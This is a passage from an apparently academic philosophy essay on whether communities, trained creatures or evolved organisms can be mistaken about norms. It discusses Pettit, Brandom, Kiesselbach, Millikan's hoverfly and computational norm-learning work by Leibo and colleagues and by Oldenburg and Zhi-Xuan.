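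Pettit's test can also deal with some errors that persist. Suppose everybody in our tribe agrees that the family's leaves are forged, and we show the guards the leaves on a table, without the people who carried them. If the guards accept leaves that they rejected at the door, they disagree with themselves, and dislike of the family is a good explanation. The test then gives us a reason to count the beatings as mistakes, even though nobody in the tribe has objected.

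Pettit's account is less helpful if no change of conditions would make people disagree. A hindrance is supposed to be whatever best explains why people disagree. If they never would, it is hard to see what could show that they were all under a hindrance, or what would make this true. Pettit might accept this limit. His account allows for many more errors than the communal account does, since it compares the tribe's judgements with those the tribe would make in other conditions.

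A larger problem is that Pettit's solution assumes the humanoids already want to detect the same pattern as their teachers, which is why they count a disagreement as a failure. If the guards wanted to keep the family out, the experiment with the table would show only that they can tell leaves from people. The reinforcement account assumed no such intentions, so its defender can't use Pettit's solution without adding a good deal to her account of what the guards are doing.

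### Sanctions as messages

A recent communal theory tries to explain norms by sanctions without using reward. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, model a person as if she had a large language model in her brain, a computer system that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a sequence of words will continue. In this theory, she decides what to do by completing a pattern, roughly by asking what a person like her does in a situation like this.

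The theory defines norms in terms of conventions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. For example, if we could edit all of someone's memories so that everyone in them greeted each other with "duck duck duck", she would start to greet people that way. A convention is *generic* if it holds throughout a large group of people who are mostly strangers. Sanctions are "utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval". A behaviour is normative when a generic convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its alternative.

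Leibo and colleagues also define what it is for a person to be sensitive to a sanction. Let *m* be her memory, and let *m′* be the same memory except that, on at least one occasion when someone did *a*, somebody else responded with *s*. In a situation *o*, she is sensitive to *s* as a negative sanction if

*p*(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < *p*(*a* | *o*, *m*).

Remembering the response makes her less likely to do *a*. This closely resembles the definition of negative reinforcement, except that the person who remembers the response need not be the person who received it. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave, even though the prime minister learns nothing. Similarly, the children who protested to the puppet didn't stop him, but their protests could count as sanctions because of what an onlooker would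 learn from them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, contrast sanctions with the rewards used in reinforcement learning, in which a computer system learns to maximise a numerical score that usually comes from outside it. A sanction is something said or done that the person has to understand, and convention determines whether it expresses approval or disapproval. In one society people show disapproval by complaining loudly, in another by laughing nervously. Leibo and colleagues retell how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood her hosts' repeated warnings against displays of emotion, so that they had to make their disapproval plainer and plainer. Their first warnings were presumably sanctions even though they didn't change what she did, and the reinforcement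 account had trouble explaining sanctions of this kind.

But the formal definition in the 2026 paper is too broad. It counts any socially caused information as a sanction if it makes someone prefer *a′* to *a* when she would otherwise have preferred *a*. If a neighbour tells a man that the roof of the hut is about to fall in, he will probably stay outside, but the neighbour hasn't expressed disapproval of going in. The paper's verbal definition excludes the warning, but only because it relies on the idea of disapproval.

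On this theory, a single guard can go wrong in the way Wright allows, by sanctioning something that others don't. A whole community can also be wrong in some ways. People may not know what their norms are. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, which they can't. People who share a culture mostly agree when someone is standing too close, but they give different answers when asked how far away one should stand. People may also be wrong about each other's views. Many may dislike a norm but keep quiet because each expects the others to object, and the norm can collapse quickly once they learn that others dislike it too.

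A community can also misjudge a particular case. In a study that Leibo and colleagues describe, Mathew and Boyd told Turkana people in Kenya stories about a warrior who had failed to contribute to a raid. Participants were more willing to endorse sanctions, such as criticising him or refusing to lend him an animal, if he was a coward than if he was unskilled. Suppose an unskilled man falls behind and everyone wrongly believes he ran away. If they all refuse to lend him an animal, they are all mistaken, because their convention is to sanction men who flee and he didn't flee. But if the Turkana came to sanction unskilled men as a matter of convention, lack of skill would violate a norm, and sanctioning him would not be a mistake.

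Leibo and colleagues extend the theory to reasoning. What counts as good evidence or a valid argument depends on a community's "epistemic norms", which, like other norms, rest on sanctions. An economist whose paper violates the axioms of expected utility, for example, can expect journals to reject it. The 2026 paper concludes that even what is rational "is ultimately controlled through sanctioning by members of the relevant community".

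But one of the paper's own examples shows why this can't fully explain correctness. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but Leibo and colleagues say the correct answer is 5 cents. Suppose a whole town said 10 cents and laughed at anyone who said 5. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone in the town could find this out by adding the prices as they do in shops. The town's answer conflicts with the arithmetic its people already agree on, so we don't need a standard from outside the town to see that the answer is wrong.

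Leibo and colleagues also say that if a community has a goal, we can grade its norms by how well they serve it. Forecasters praise each other for updating their beliefs on new evidence, but whether updating improves their forecasts depends on what happens. The 2026 paper cites a study of Hadza bow makers, who make effective bows by following tradition but systematically lack knowledge of some design trade-offs. If they all believed something false about those trade-offs, their agreement wouldn't change how the bows shot.

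The theory is least useful for explaining moral error. Leibo and colleagues mention slavery as a social order that people once considered appropriate and now see as morally abhorrent. Both judgments are described as attitudes. The theory can account for a later community disapproving of what an earlier one approved of, but not for the earlier one being mistaken. Leibo and colleagues reject any objective "view from nowhere", though they leave open whether some moral truths are universal. This limit is not a defect in a theory of what people *treat* as appropriate, and they call their view of rationality descriptive. The theory would become a communal account of correctness only if they added that nothing besides a community's attitudes could make an action right or wrong.

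### Learning a rule without seeing anyone punished

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) show in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* that computer agents can learn shared rules without sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly comply with it. When another agent acts against its own interests, the observing agent takes this as evidence that a norm is in force.

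Suppose a visitor to the hut watches a woman in heavy rain walk past the open door, fetch a leaf and only then go in. Suppose also that nine people in ten would do this if there were a leaf rule, and one in ten if there were none. If the visitor first thinks it equally likely that there is a rule or not, he should raise the probability of a rule to 0.9 by Bayes' theorem. If a second person does the same, the probability rises to about 0.99, even though nobody has punished anyone.

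The experiments use a Markov game, in which several agents repeatedly choose actions that together determine what happens next. The agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a river gets dirty. A norm is a function that takes the history of an agent's behaviour and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it didn't. In one experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents that were certain of five norms, such as one requiring the cleaner to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The learner considered 68 possible norms. This finite list excludes most of Kripke's strange alternatives by design. Some of the 68 still overlapped, and the learner often accepted several rules when one would have been enough.

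After 300 steps, the learner had found, on average, 83 per cent of the five norms in force, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were genuine. It therefore accepted roughly 13 norms, about four of them genuine. It also tended to miss a norm that required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed.

We can call these mistakes because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan knew which norms they had given the experienced agents. For example, the learner came to believe that agents mustn't move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. The others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty, so nobody ever broke this "rule". The formal framework defines believing in a norm as believing that all the agents will comply with it nearly all the time, and by that definition the learner's belief was true. It was false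 only by a second standard that the study also relies on, which is whether the experienced agents had accepted the norm.

In other experiments, three learners with different roles had no teacher who was certain of the norms. They watched each other, tried out possible norms, and came to agree on several. Many of these were useless, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call them "silly". But a silly norm can still be in force, and once all three agents accepted one, they could be wrong only about how often they complied with it. When the researchers replaced agents over several generations, the populations usually kept a prohibition on eating too many apples but forgot the obligations they had started with. It is at least as natural to say that these obligations had lapsed as to say that the later agents were neglecting them.

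Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of these experiments, but they suggest how to add them. On their view, a sanction is evidence that a norm exists and also gives others a motive to comply. This seems to conflict with the reinforcement account, since we don't usually call something evidence for itself. If a beating is evidence that entering without a leaf is wrong, it seems the beating could have happened even if entering that way were correct.

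A single beating could be mistaken. The visitor at the hut should allow that a guard may be drunk or settling a quarrel. If he assumed that guards only beat people under a rule, he would have to take one beating as proof of a rule. But it doesn't follow that all the beatings could be mistaken. One voter's answer to a pollster is evidence of what most voters think, and that voter may be in the minority, but most voters can't be. Leibo and colleagues can treat sanctions in the same way. Each sanction is evidence of a general pattern of sanctioning, and the norm depends on that pattern.

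In the Markov game, the rule is less closely tied to sanctions. The function that represents a norm classifies behaviour without taking anyone's response into account, so every sanction in a population could conflict with it. If the whole tribe started to beat people who carried good leaves, an observer could say that each beating punished somebody for complying with the leaf rule. But she couldn't conclude that the tribe was making mistakes unless the leaf rule was still its rule, and she can't learn that from the function.

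## Does it help if punishments are themselves subject to norms?

A guard can beat someone by mistake only if there is a right and a wrong way to hand out beatings. The reinforcement account can't make this distinction, because it describes a beating only by its effect on later behaviour. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom therefore keeps the idea that people treat an action as wrong by punishing it, but denies that punishing is the same as reinforcing. On his view, punishing is itself an action that people can perform correctly or incorrectly.

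In a passage that Marchettoni quotes, Brandom distinguishes understanding assessment as sanctioning from understanding sanctioning as reinforcement. In the ordinary sense, rewarding someone means giving her something good, and punishing her means doing something bad to her. Brandom points out that "benefit" and "harm" have normative senses too, and he thinks these are probably the primary ones. A theorist who replaces them with probabilities needs an argument for that extra step.

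### A ban from the festival

Suppose the tribe stops beating people who enter the hut without a leaf and instead takes away their right to attend the next weekly festival. Brandom uses a ban of this kind as an example (p. 43). He calls a beating an external sanction because we can describe it without normative words. The ban is an internal sanction because it consists in a change in what the offender may do.

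A ban from the festival need not discourage the act it punishes. A man who hates festivals may start entering the hut without a leaf to get out of going. By the definition of reinforcement, the tribe is then rewarding him, but he has still lost the right to attend. Conversely, a rival who ties a man to a tree on the night of the festival keeps him away, as a ban might, without taking away his right to go. And a banned woman who sneaks in is at the festival without being entitled to be there.

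Norms for punishment also make it easy to describe a mistaken punishment. Suppose that at dusk the guards ban a woman whose leaf was good. If the tribe has a rule that a ban holds once the guards have announced it, like a ruling by Hart's scorer, she must stay away. If the rule is instead that a ban holds only if the entry was wrong, she may attend whatever the guards say. The guards misapplied the leaf rule in both cases. But to describe their mistake we had to use "may", "must" and "wrong", the words that the reinforcement account was meant to explain.

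### What "norms all the way down" means

If the woman has lost the right to attend, attending would be wrong. On Brandom's approach, this means the others would treat her attendance as wrong, and so sanction it. We can then ask what that sanction is.

Perhaps the tribe beats anyone who attends the festival while banned. But then, as Heath (2001) points out in *Brandom et les sources de la normativité*, we can leave out the ban and say that the tribe beats people who enter the hut without a leaf and later attend the festival. This pattern is longer than the original one, but it is still a pattern of beatings and has the same problems.

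The sanction for attending could also be internal. Suppose someone who attends while banned may not speak at the council, someone who speaks there without the right may not join the hunt, and someone who joins the hunt anyway may not use the hut, even with a leaf. No chain of sanctions now ends in a beating. The norms form a web in which breaking one changes what a person may do under another.

Brandom holds that a practice like this is coherent, and that it could be "norms all the way down" (p. 44). However far we follow the sanctions, we can't replace words like "may" and "entitled" with a description of bare behaviour. His reason is the gerrymandering objection. As Trafford explains, if sanctioning were only a regularity or a disposition, we would have to ask again which rule the sanctions enforce, so the sanctions must themselves be normative.

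Norms can depend on people even if the slogan is true. Brandom calls norms creatures of ours and thinks that people's attitudes bring them about. Marchettoni explains how this fits with the slogan. Communities with exactly the same attitudes also have the same norms, but Brandom denies that we can describe those attitudes in purely physical terms, so it does not follow that the physical facts determine the norms.

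Heath doubts that a practice with only internal sanctions could work. If a man banned from the festival goes anyway, the tribe can only tell him he may not speak at the council. If he speaks there, it can only tell him he may not hunt. Heath thinks a practice needs some external sanction as a last resort to withstand someone determined to defy it. It would also be hard to bring up children without external sanctions, such as refusing to hand something over until the child asks nicely.

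Brandom could accept both points, because they concern how a practice survives and how people learn it. A language might die out if nobody taught it, but teaching is not what makes its sentences grammatical. Still, the point about children matters for the origin of norms, because a creature that does not yet follow any norms cannot respond to the loss of a right as such. The first sanctions it learns from must presumably be external.

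Heath concludes that Brandom refuses on principle to explain norms in more basic terms. People who want such an explanation usually think causes are less mysterious than norms, but claims about causes involve what must happen and what could have happened, and nobody has a settled account of necessity and possibility in plainer terms. Brandom starts from commitment and entitlement, just as his opponents start from necessity and possibility. As Heath says, this shows only that Brandom is no worse off than they are. To show that he is better off, Brandom has to explain more from his starting point than they can from theirs, so the first chapter's argument depends on the rest of the book.

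### Two people and a tree

Most of the rest of *Making It Explicit* is about language. For Brandom, to make a claim is to take on a commitment. Someone who says that a cloth is red is also committed to its being coloured and to its not being blue. Speakers keep track of what they and others are committed and entitled to say, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Each person keeps her own record, and there is no official scorer like the one in Hart's game.

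In chapter 8, Brandom uses these records to explain how a claim can be correct or incorrect regardless of what anyone thinks. For each speaker, a scorekeeper distinguishes between what the speaker thinks follows from her claims and what really follows. The scorekeeper uses her own understanding of the facts to work out what really follows.

Suppose that the hut requires a hornbeam leaf, and that beech leaves look much the same. A visitor arrives with a leaf, and two guards, Tom and Nora, agree that it came from the tree by the well. Tom thinks that tree is a hornbeam, and Nora thinks it is a beech. Their records look like this:

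| | What Tom takes to follow | What Nora takes to follow | What really follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's record | The visitor may enter | The visitor may not enter | The visitor may enter |
| Nora's record | The visitor may enter | The visitor may not enter | The visitor may not enter |

Nora thinks Tom has unknowingly committed himself to the claim that the visitor has a beech leaf. She can say that Tom believes *of a beech leaf* that it will get its owner into the hut. Tom wouldn't put it that way, because "a beech leaf" is Nora's description of the leaf. But they can disagree only if they are talking about the same leaf. *Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach 2012) explains that Brandom relies here on words such as "it", which let one speaker take over another's reference even though they believe different things about the object.

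Tom can also apply the distinction to himself. If he looks at the bark the next morning and sees that the tree is a beech, he will say he was wrong yesterday to think the visitor was entitled to enter. He can also understand the idea that the whole tribe is wrong. "This is a beech leaf" rules out its being a hornbeam leaf, but "everyone takes this to be a beech leaf" does not, so the two claims differ in content, whoever makes them.

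Brandom concludes that every perspective contains a distinction between what is correct and what someone takes to be correct, although people may disagree about where it falls. He doesn't give anyone the final say on where it falls, not even the whole community. This improves on theories that appeal to communal verdicts, because it doesn't imply that the majority is right.

But what Tom records as really following is just what he takes to follow, and the same is true of Nora, because nobody can record something as a real consequence while thinking that it isn't one. An observer who described only their attitudes could say that Tom takes the visitor to be entitled to enter, that Nora doesn't, and that each thinks the other is mistaken. To say which of them is right, she would have to say what kind of tree it is, which would make her a third scorekeeper.

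Neither guard uses "correct" to mean "what I think" or "what we think", so the correctness they are arguing about is more than a difference between their attitudes. The tree can settle their dispute only if "hornbeam" already has a definite meaning, and on Brandom's theory this depends on norms for using the word. Scorekeeping shows how people who follow norms can distinguish being right from seeming right, but not what makes it the case that they follow one norm for "hornbeam" rather than another.

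Jürgen Habermas doubted that Brandom's account of objectivity succeeds in the end, and Brandom calls the doubt understandable in *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*. Gideon Rosen had already raised a more specific objection in *Who Makes the Rules around Here?* (1997). According to Kiesselbach, the objection is that chapter 8 separates actual commitments from acknowledged ones only where language is involved. A tribe that has sticks but no language cannot keep records like Tom and Nora's, so its guards still cannot be mistaken in this way.

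### What is Emma punishing John for?

In *Making It Implicit*, Hattiangadi argues that Brandom's theory still rests on behaviour. On her reading, an action is correct or incorrect because people attribute this status to it through practical attitudes, which consist in dispositions to sanction. She quotes a passage (p. 166) in which Brandom says that we can explain such an attitude, "to begin with", as a disposition or willingness to impose sanctions. He adds that we can describe some punishments without normative words and others only with them.

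Her dilemma is about how to describe these sanctions. In her example, Emma, who has no concepts, punishes John for something he said by turning him away from a festival.

Emma's behaviour alone still doesn't tell us whether she is enforcing a rule about blue or one about grue. If she punishes John with a ban instead of a beating, we have to ask not only what the punishment is for but also what he has lost. She has turned him away from a few festivals, which fits his having lost the right to attend festivals, the right to walk on that field, or the right to attend festivals when there is no eclipse.

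We could instead say that Emma judges John to have broken a particular commitment. She is then punishing him for something definite, but her judgement must itself be governed by norms, so the regress of rules begins again.

Hattiangadi also considers whether Emma might detect that what John did was wrong. His action would then be wrong before anyone reacted to it, and Emma could judge it correctly or incorrectly. This would answer the collapse argument, but Brandom could not accept it, because he thinks that people's attitudes create norms.

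Brandom would say that the dilemma leaves out practical ability. Emma may be able to tell correct uses of "red" from incorrect ones without having a rule in mind, much as people can ride a bicycle without knowing the mechanics. This is a reasonable description of an English speaker. But we already know what a cyclist is trying to do, whereas we still need to explain why Emma's ability is to tell red from blue and not an ability that also involves grue. We can't explain this by citing the norms of her practice, because those norms are what we are trying to explain.

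The dilemma therefore shows that Brandom hasn't explained how there could be norms in practices without language, though it doesn't show that there are none. Hattiangadi thinks he dismisses theories based on dispositions too quickly, and that a better theory of this kind could provide a foundation for his account of language.

Marchettoni argues that even internal sanctions can be described in terms of dispositions. He imagines a community in which everyone must perform a task from a set A. Someone who fails has to perform a task from a set B, and someone who fails again has to perform one from a set C. These sanctions only change what a member has to do, but a member who keeps failing eventually suffers an external sanction.

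Marchettoni represents a disposition as a set of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is how the person behaves in it. He adds second-order dispositions, which change these pairs in response to what others do. Suppose Tom enters the hut without a leaf and the tribe bans him from the festival. His neighbours' dispositions used to include the pair (Tom arrives at the festival, make room for him), but now include (Tom arrives at the festival, turn him away) instead. On Marchettoni's view, we can describe the attitudes involved in the ban by listing such changes, without mentioning rights.

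He is probably right that such a list is possible. But suppose that after the ban, 50 of Tom's neighbours turn him away and nine make room for him. The nine may have forgotten the ban, they may be defying it, or it may not apply to them because they are his family. The list is compatible with all three explanations. Marchettoni accepts that no shared norm is then left, which is his objection to Brandom. Someone who is sure that Tom has lost a right could just as well take this as a reason to think that attitudes are more than dispositions, though she would then have to say what else they are.

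### Can taking something to be wrong come first?

Brandom puts attitudes before statuses. He aims to explain how actions can *be* correct or incorrect in terms of people treating them as correct or incorrect. According to Hattiangadi, Rosen argues that there is no sensible way to understand this idea.

If an entry's being wrong consists in people taking it to be wrong, then those who take it to be wrong must be taking it that people take it to be wrong. The same analysis applies to what those people take to be the case, and so on without end, so we never learn what anyone is attributing to the entry. Usually, people have some idea of what a property is before they attribute it to something. Someone who takes a coin to be counterfeit, for example, already has some idea of what makes a coin counterfeit.

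Brandom's considered view is that we can replace talk of statuses only with talk of *proper* attitudes (p. 626). On this view, an entry is wrong if it would be proper to treat it as wrong, whether or not anyone does so. This avoids the collapse argument, since the guards may treat an entry as wrong when it would not be proper to do so. But Rosen, in a line that Kiesselbach quotes, compares the view to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer. This is true, but it doesn't explain what makes a painting a Vermeer. An art historian can add that the attribution is correct if Vermeer painted the picture, but Brandom can't add anything similar about norms in general without relying on standards that do not come from attitudes.

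With money, taking something to have a status does seem to help give it that status. Hattiangadi grants this, but points out that we can explain money by people's beliefs and intentions about coins and notes. Brandom cannot explain norms this way, because he uses norms to explain beliefs.

### Kiesselbach's market

Kiesselbach thinks the case of money can help Brandom anyway. He describes people's attitudes to money as dispositions to exchange it, which we can specify without normative words. He agrees there is a circle but thinks it lies in the practice, not in the explanation of it.

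A dollar note is valuable because enough people, not just one, are disposed to exchange it for goods. Once it has value, it is appropriate for each person to value it, so the traders' attitudes together make each trader's attitude appropriate. Individuals can still make mistakes. Someone who thinks a new Rolls-Royce is worth only $1,000 is wrong, even if he would not pay more for it himself, because he could sell it for many times that amount.

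People have little reason to correct a trader who asks too little for his goods, since they profit from his mistake. Kiesselbach therefore suspects that the evolution of rule-following began with the danger of loss, not with sanctions. This would help to explain how a norm could exist without punishment, though we would need to say what counts as a loss for the creatures that follow it.

Kiesselbach adds that a theorist who talks about norms is taking part in a practice. In *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status*, a shorter paper on the same subject, he imagines a theorist who says that a banknote is worth one loaf of bread in a market where everyone else exchanges it for two. If she means what she says, she should be happy to sell her notes at that price. The other traders will hurry to buy them, and if she sells ten she will get ten loaves instead of twenty. She may bring the price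 down if the market is small, but in a large market she will just become poorer.

Kiesselbach thinks claims about meaning work in the same way. Suppose a customer in a restaurant orders water and gets tea, because the waiter uses "water" for any liquid that is at least 99 per cent H₂O. The customer tells him that in a restaurant "water" means clear H₂O, and the waiter adopts this use when talking to him. The customer's claim is then correct partly because he made it. The customer could instead have adopted the waiter's use and asked for cold bottled H₂O with nothing added. In a larger group, one person's unusual proposal about a word will probably fail because the others ignore it.

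Similarly, when a member of the tribe says that an entry was wrong, she shows how she is disposed to treat such entries and encourages the others to do the same. A philosopher who then says that her attitude is proper is also taking part in this practice. Kiesselbach compares this to calibration, in which people adjust their responses to one another until they can cooperate smoothly.

Money shows that a circle of attitudes can be real and harmless. But the communal account fits cases like money best. It fits trees less well, because a whole tribe can be wrong about them.

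Kiesselbach can explain some mistakes of this kind. He thinks that when people use a word like "gold", they implicitly defer to present or future experts. Archimedes could therefore have been wrong about whether something was gold even if nobody at the time could have corrected him. But the tribe needs a language before its members can defer to experts in this way.

Kiesselbach also thinks we can say that a whole community is wrong by its own standards. Suppose everyone suddenly starts to use "water" for tea in restaurants. We can imagine ourselves as members of the community and say that they are all misusing the word. He admits that we would still be right, so not quite everyone has gone wrong. Another theorist could say instead that the word has changed its meaning. Kiesselbach thinks it is pointless to argue about which theorist is right unless the new usage involves an inconsistency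 that both recognise.

This may be true of "water", but it is much harder to accept in the case of the unpopular family whose members have good leaves. They want to know whether the guards are breaking the tribe's rule or enforcing a new one, even if the guards behave consistently. If the tribe can speak, its members may still say that anyone with a good leaf may enter, and the family can point out the inconsistency. But on Kiesselbach's account, the family has nothing to dispute if the tribe has no language and can only beat people with sticks.

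By the end of his paper, Kiesselbach says the account has become an elucidation of what people do when they talk about norms, rather than an explanation of norms from facts about attitudes. This removes much of the objection that the account is circular, but it also means that the account no longer explains how norms could arise among creatures that had none.

### Answers from inside a practice

Salis replies that Hattiangadi creates the problem herself by treating sanctions as mere behaviour. On Salis's account, someone who acts and someone who assesses the action have expectations of each other, and a sanction changes what one of them is entitled to do. In this setting, even a blow with a stick is a move in a game. Salis therefore thinks the stick should not be the model for sanctions in general.

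He calls his reading of Brandom expressivist. On this reading, words like "entitled" and "wrong" let people say what they were already doing in practice. For example, players who don't yet have a word for handball may still object when someone picks up the ball. Having the word lets them discuss the objection and refine the rule. Brandom aims to describe a practice more and more fully from the inside, and he doesn't need to build the practice out of something else.

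Salis therefore rejects the demand to say, from outside the practice, which commitment John was punished for breaking. People who belong to the practice already know which one it was, and an outsider has given up the point of view needed to find out.

This is plausible when an outsider watches people play bridge. He can think of countless rules that fit what he sees, but the players may still be following a definite one. However, players can be wrong about the rules too. Suppose an eclipse begins, and one guard is sure the tribe has always required a feather during an eclipse, while another is sure it requires a leaf. Both belong to the practice, and at least one of them does not know its rule. If Salis says they will settle it through further moves and assessments, we can ask whether they will settle it correctly.

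Heath is less willing than Salis to do without an explanation of how norms arise from social interaction. He thinks Brandom should have given one, and very nearly did. He begins by comparing norms with beliefs. A person playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by treating it as if it wanted to win, but she could also ignore these supposed wants and look at its program. When two people play poker, each has beliefs about what the other believes, including what the other believes about her. They interpret each other, so nobody else has to interpret them, and an observer who left this out would miss part of why they act as they do.

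Heath proposes a similar solution for sanctions. He has the visitor and the guard sanction each other, instead of adding more people to punish the guard. As Salis summarises the model, each makes moves that create expectations and sanctions the other's moves according to whether they meet those expectations. This is a game in the mathematical sense, and it can have several equilibria, which are outcomes that neither player can improve for herself by changing only her own choice.

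A simple game illustrates the idea. A visitor brings either a leaf or a feather, and a guard chooses whether to admit people with leaves or people with feathers. If their choices match, each gets one point, and otherwise neither gets anything.

| | Guard admits leaves | Guard admits feathers |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor brings a leaf | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Visitor brings a feather | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table has two equilibria, one with leaves and one with feathers. Suppose the players have settled on leaves. A visitor who brings a feather goes against the guard's expectation, and the guard turns him away. A guard who turns away a visitor with a leaf goes against the visitor's expectation, and the visitor protests. Each can therefore go wrong by a standard he didn't set alone, and they don't need elders to watch them.

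Mutual sanctions give each player a check on the other, which is better than adding more and more levels of punishment. But if both players come to expect feathers, neither can say that they have *mistakenly* abandoned the leaf rule, because the game contains no standard except their shared expectations. The table also doesn't show which rule they have settled on. Until there is an eclipse, "bring a leaf" and "bring a leaf except during an eclipse" describe the same equilibrium, so mutual sanctions do not solve the gerrymandering problem.

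McDowell avoids these difficulties by refusing to explain norms from outside. According to Hattiangadi, he thinks the regress arises only because philosophers imagine a thought as something that "stands there" until somebody interprets it. A teacher who means "add two" has no sign in her mind that she still has to interpret. If we give up this picture, we no longer need sanctions to connect the rule with its applications. Philosophers call this position quietism because it aims to remove the apparent need for a theory instead of providing one.

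Hattiangadi replies that the regress can arise without this picture, as long as a thinker must follow rules and must understand them to follow them. She also denies that Brandom can simply become a quietist, because he accepts the demand for an explanation and says he wants to meet it, whereas McDowell rejects an assumption behind that demand.

McDowell can say that the guards made a mistake about the good leaves without explaining the mistake in terms of anything else. His position is consistent, and it may be all we need for people whose language and customs we share. But it is little help when we are not sure whether a creature is following a rule at all.

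### Creatures with sticks

Circular explanations can be useful. Someone who already knows how to play chess can learn more about checkmate from an account of check, and more about check from an account of what would happen to the king. Similarly, people who already follow norms can learn from the festival example how punishments and rights depend on each other. If Brandom wanted only to show such connections, the circularity in his account would be harmless. He does say at the beginning of *Making It Explicit* that he is not trying to replace normative words with naturalistic ones.

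But Brandom also wants to describe where norms begin. In his 1997 *Replies* to critics, which Hattiangadi quotes, he says that he is committed to there being norms in the practices of creatures without language or concepts. These creatures could treat each other's actions as correct or incorrect, for example by beating each other with sticks. Brandom says that such practices come before linguistic ones in the order of explanation. This makes it hard to read the example of the sticks as only a contrast to his real view.

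Suppose two groups of these creatures hit anyone who enters a hut without a leaf, and both groups have exactly the same dispositions and history. If one group could have a norm while the other had only a habit of hitting, then dispositions and history do not determine whether the creatures have a norm. If our interpretation makes the difference, their norms depend on us, but Brandom wanted them to come from the creatures' own attitudes.

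If the groups cannot differ in this way, their dispositions and history determine whether they have a norm. Brandom could accept this and still deny that anyone can explain in non-normative words how they determine it. That position would be consistent and would not commit him to a reduction. But then we would not learn from his claim that the creatures treat entry as wrong by hitting people what distinguishes treating entry as wrong from merely hitting people who enter.

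So the circle is a problem in the story about the creatures with sticks, but not in the account of people who can already argue about leaves. Brandom can allow for mistaken punishments because he no longer defines punishment as reinforcement. But this leaves unexplained what makes a particular blow right or wrong when nobody can yet say what it is for. To find that out from the creatures themselves, we would have to compare the blow with something other than their present reactions, such as what their training or evolutionary history had prepared them to respond to.

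## Can a history of training or selection supply a standard of error?

A guard may strike because somebody trained him to, or because his ancestors survived by striking in certain circumstances. Nothing he does today can change that history, so if it sets a standard, he can fail to meet it even when everyone around him would have struck too. According to *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, the most popular explanation of how an animal's inner state can be in error treats the error as a malfunction, a failure to do what the state is for.

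### The hoverfly

Ruth Garrett Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) offers an account of this kind as a solution to Kripke's problem. She argues that to mean to follow a rule is to have following it as a purpose, and that to go wrong is to fail in that purpose. Some purposes are explicit, as when someone tells herself to add. But that person has to take her own instruction in one way rather than another, and if she needed a further instruction to settle which, the regress of rules would start again. The most basic purposes must therefore be ones that nobody has put into words, even silently.

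Millikan thinks these are biological purposes. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why there are still hearts. Elsewhere, Millikan defines the function of an organ or instinct roughly as something its ancestors did that helped them to multiply.

Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off to intercept passing females. Females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so a fixed formula gives the turn he has to make. The turn equals the angle of the target's image from the centre of his retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees a second, he has to turn through 130 degrees (60 − 10 − 180 = −130, where the minus sign gives the direction).

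Millikan calls this the proximal hoverfly rule, because it concerns what happens at the retina. By following it, the male serves a more distant rule, "If you see a female, catch it." But males also chase pebbles and distant birds, and a male that chases a bird follows the first rule and fails the second. He may do this far more often than he chases females, but his male ancestors had offspring only by catching females. Similarly, the function of a sperm's tail is to get it to an egg, although most sperm never reach one.

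The account therefore separates what a creature should do from what it does and from what it is disposed to do. A blind male has no disposition to make the right turns, but making them is still one of his purposes. If a gust of wind blows a male round to the right heading, he acts in accord with the rule without following it, because his nerves and muscles did not produce the turn the way his ancestors' did.

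Millikan also answers the gerrymandering objection. Suppose no female hoverfly has ever crossed a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees a second. All past successes then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which requires the usual turns at other speeds and no turn at those. Millikan replies that the extra clause plays no part in explaining those successes. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it has a fur lining, not because it has a fur lining and is red. She adds that even if every male had a blind spot at those speeds and stayed put, they would all be failing by their species' own standard, because staying put never helped any male to reproduce.

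This reply assumes that the quoverfly rule is the plain rule with something added, and not the other way round. Millikan says openly that she is relying on a distinction between natural and artificial properties that Lewis also relied on.

She also leaves part of Kripke's demand unmet. He wanted a fact that would show why the woman is justified in answering 125. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) point out, Millikan thinks we mean plus rather than quus for "external" reasons. The woman could not find those reasons by examining her own mind. Millikan also does not say how lessons in arithmetic give people the purpose of adding. She thinks very general inherited principles of concept formation must be at work but leaves it to psychologists to find them, so for now the hoverfly illustrates her theory better than the woman does.

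### What the beatings were for

Customs can also have a history of this kind, if people copy them and the useful ones last longer. Suppose the hut holds the tribe's seed, and the leaf rule kept out strangers who didn't know the valley's trees. Tribes whose guards enforced the rule kept their seed and survived, and the others starved. The beatings then have a purpose, and a guard who beats a woman at dusk when she has a good leaf fails to serve it, whatever the other guards think. Eclipses play no part in this explanation, so we can reject the eclipse rule.

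This history might also distinguish the tribe that spares mothers with newborn babies from the tribe that beats an unpopular family. If sparing mothers helped the first tribe survive, the exception is part of what its guards should do. The second tribe's beatings of the family were mistakes if they did nothing to keep the custom going.

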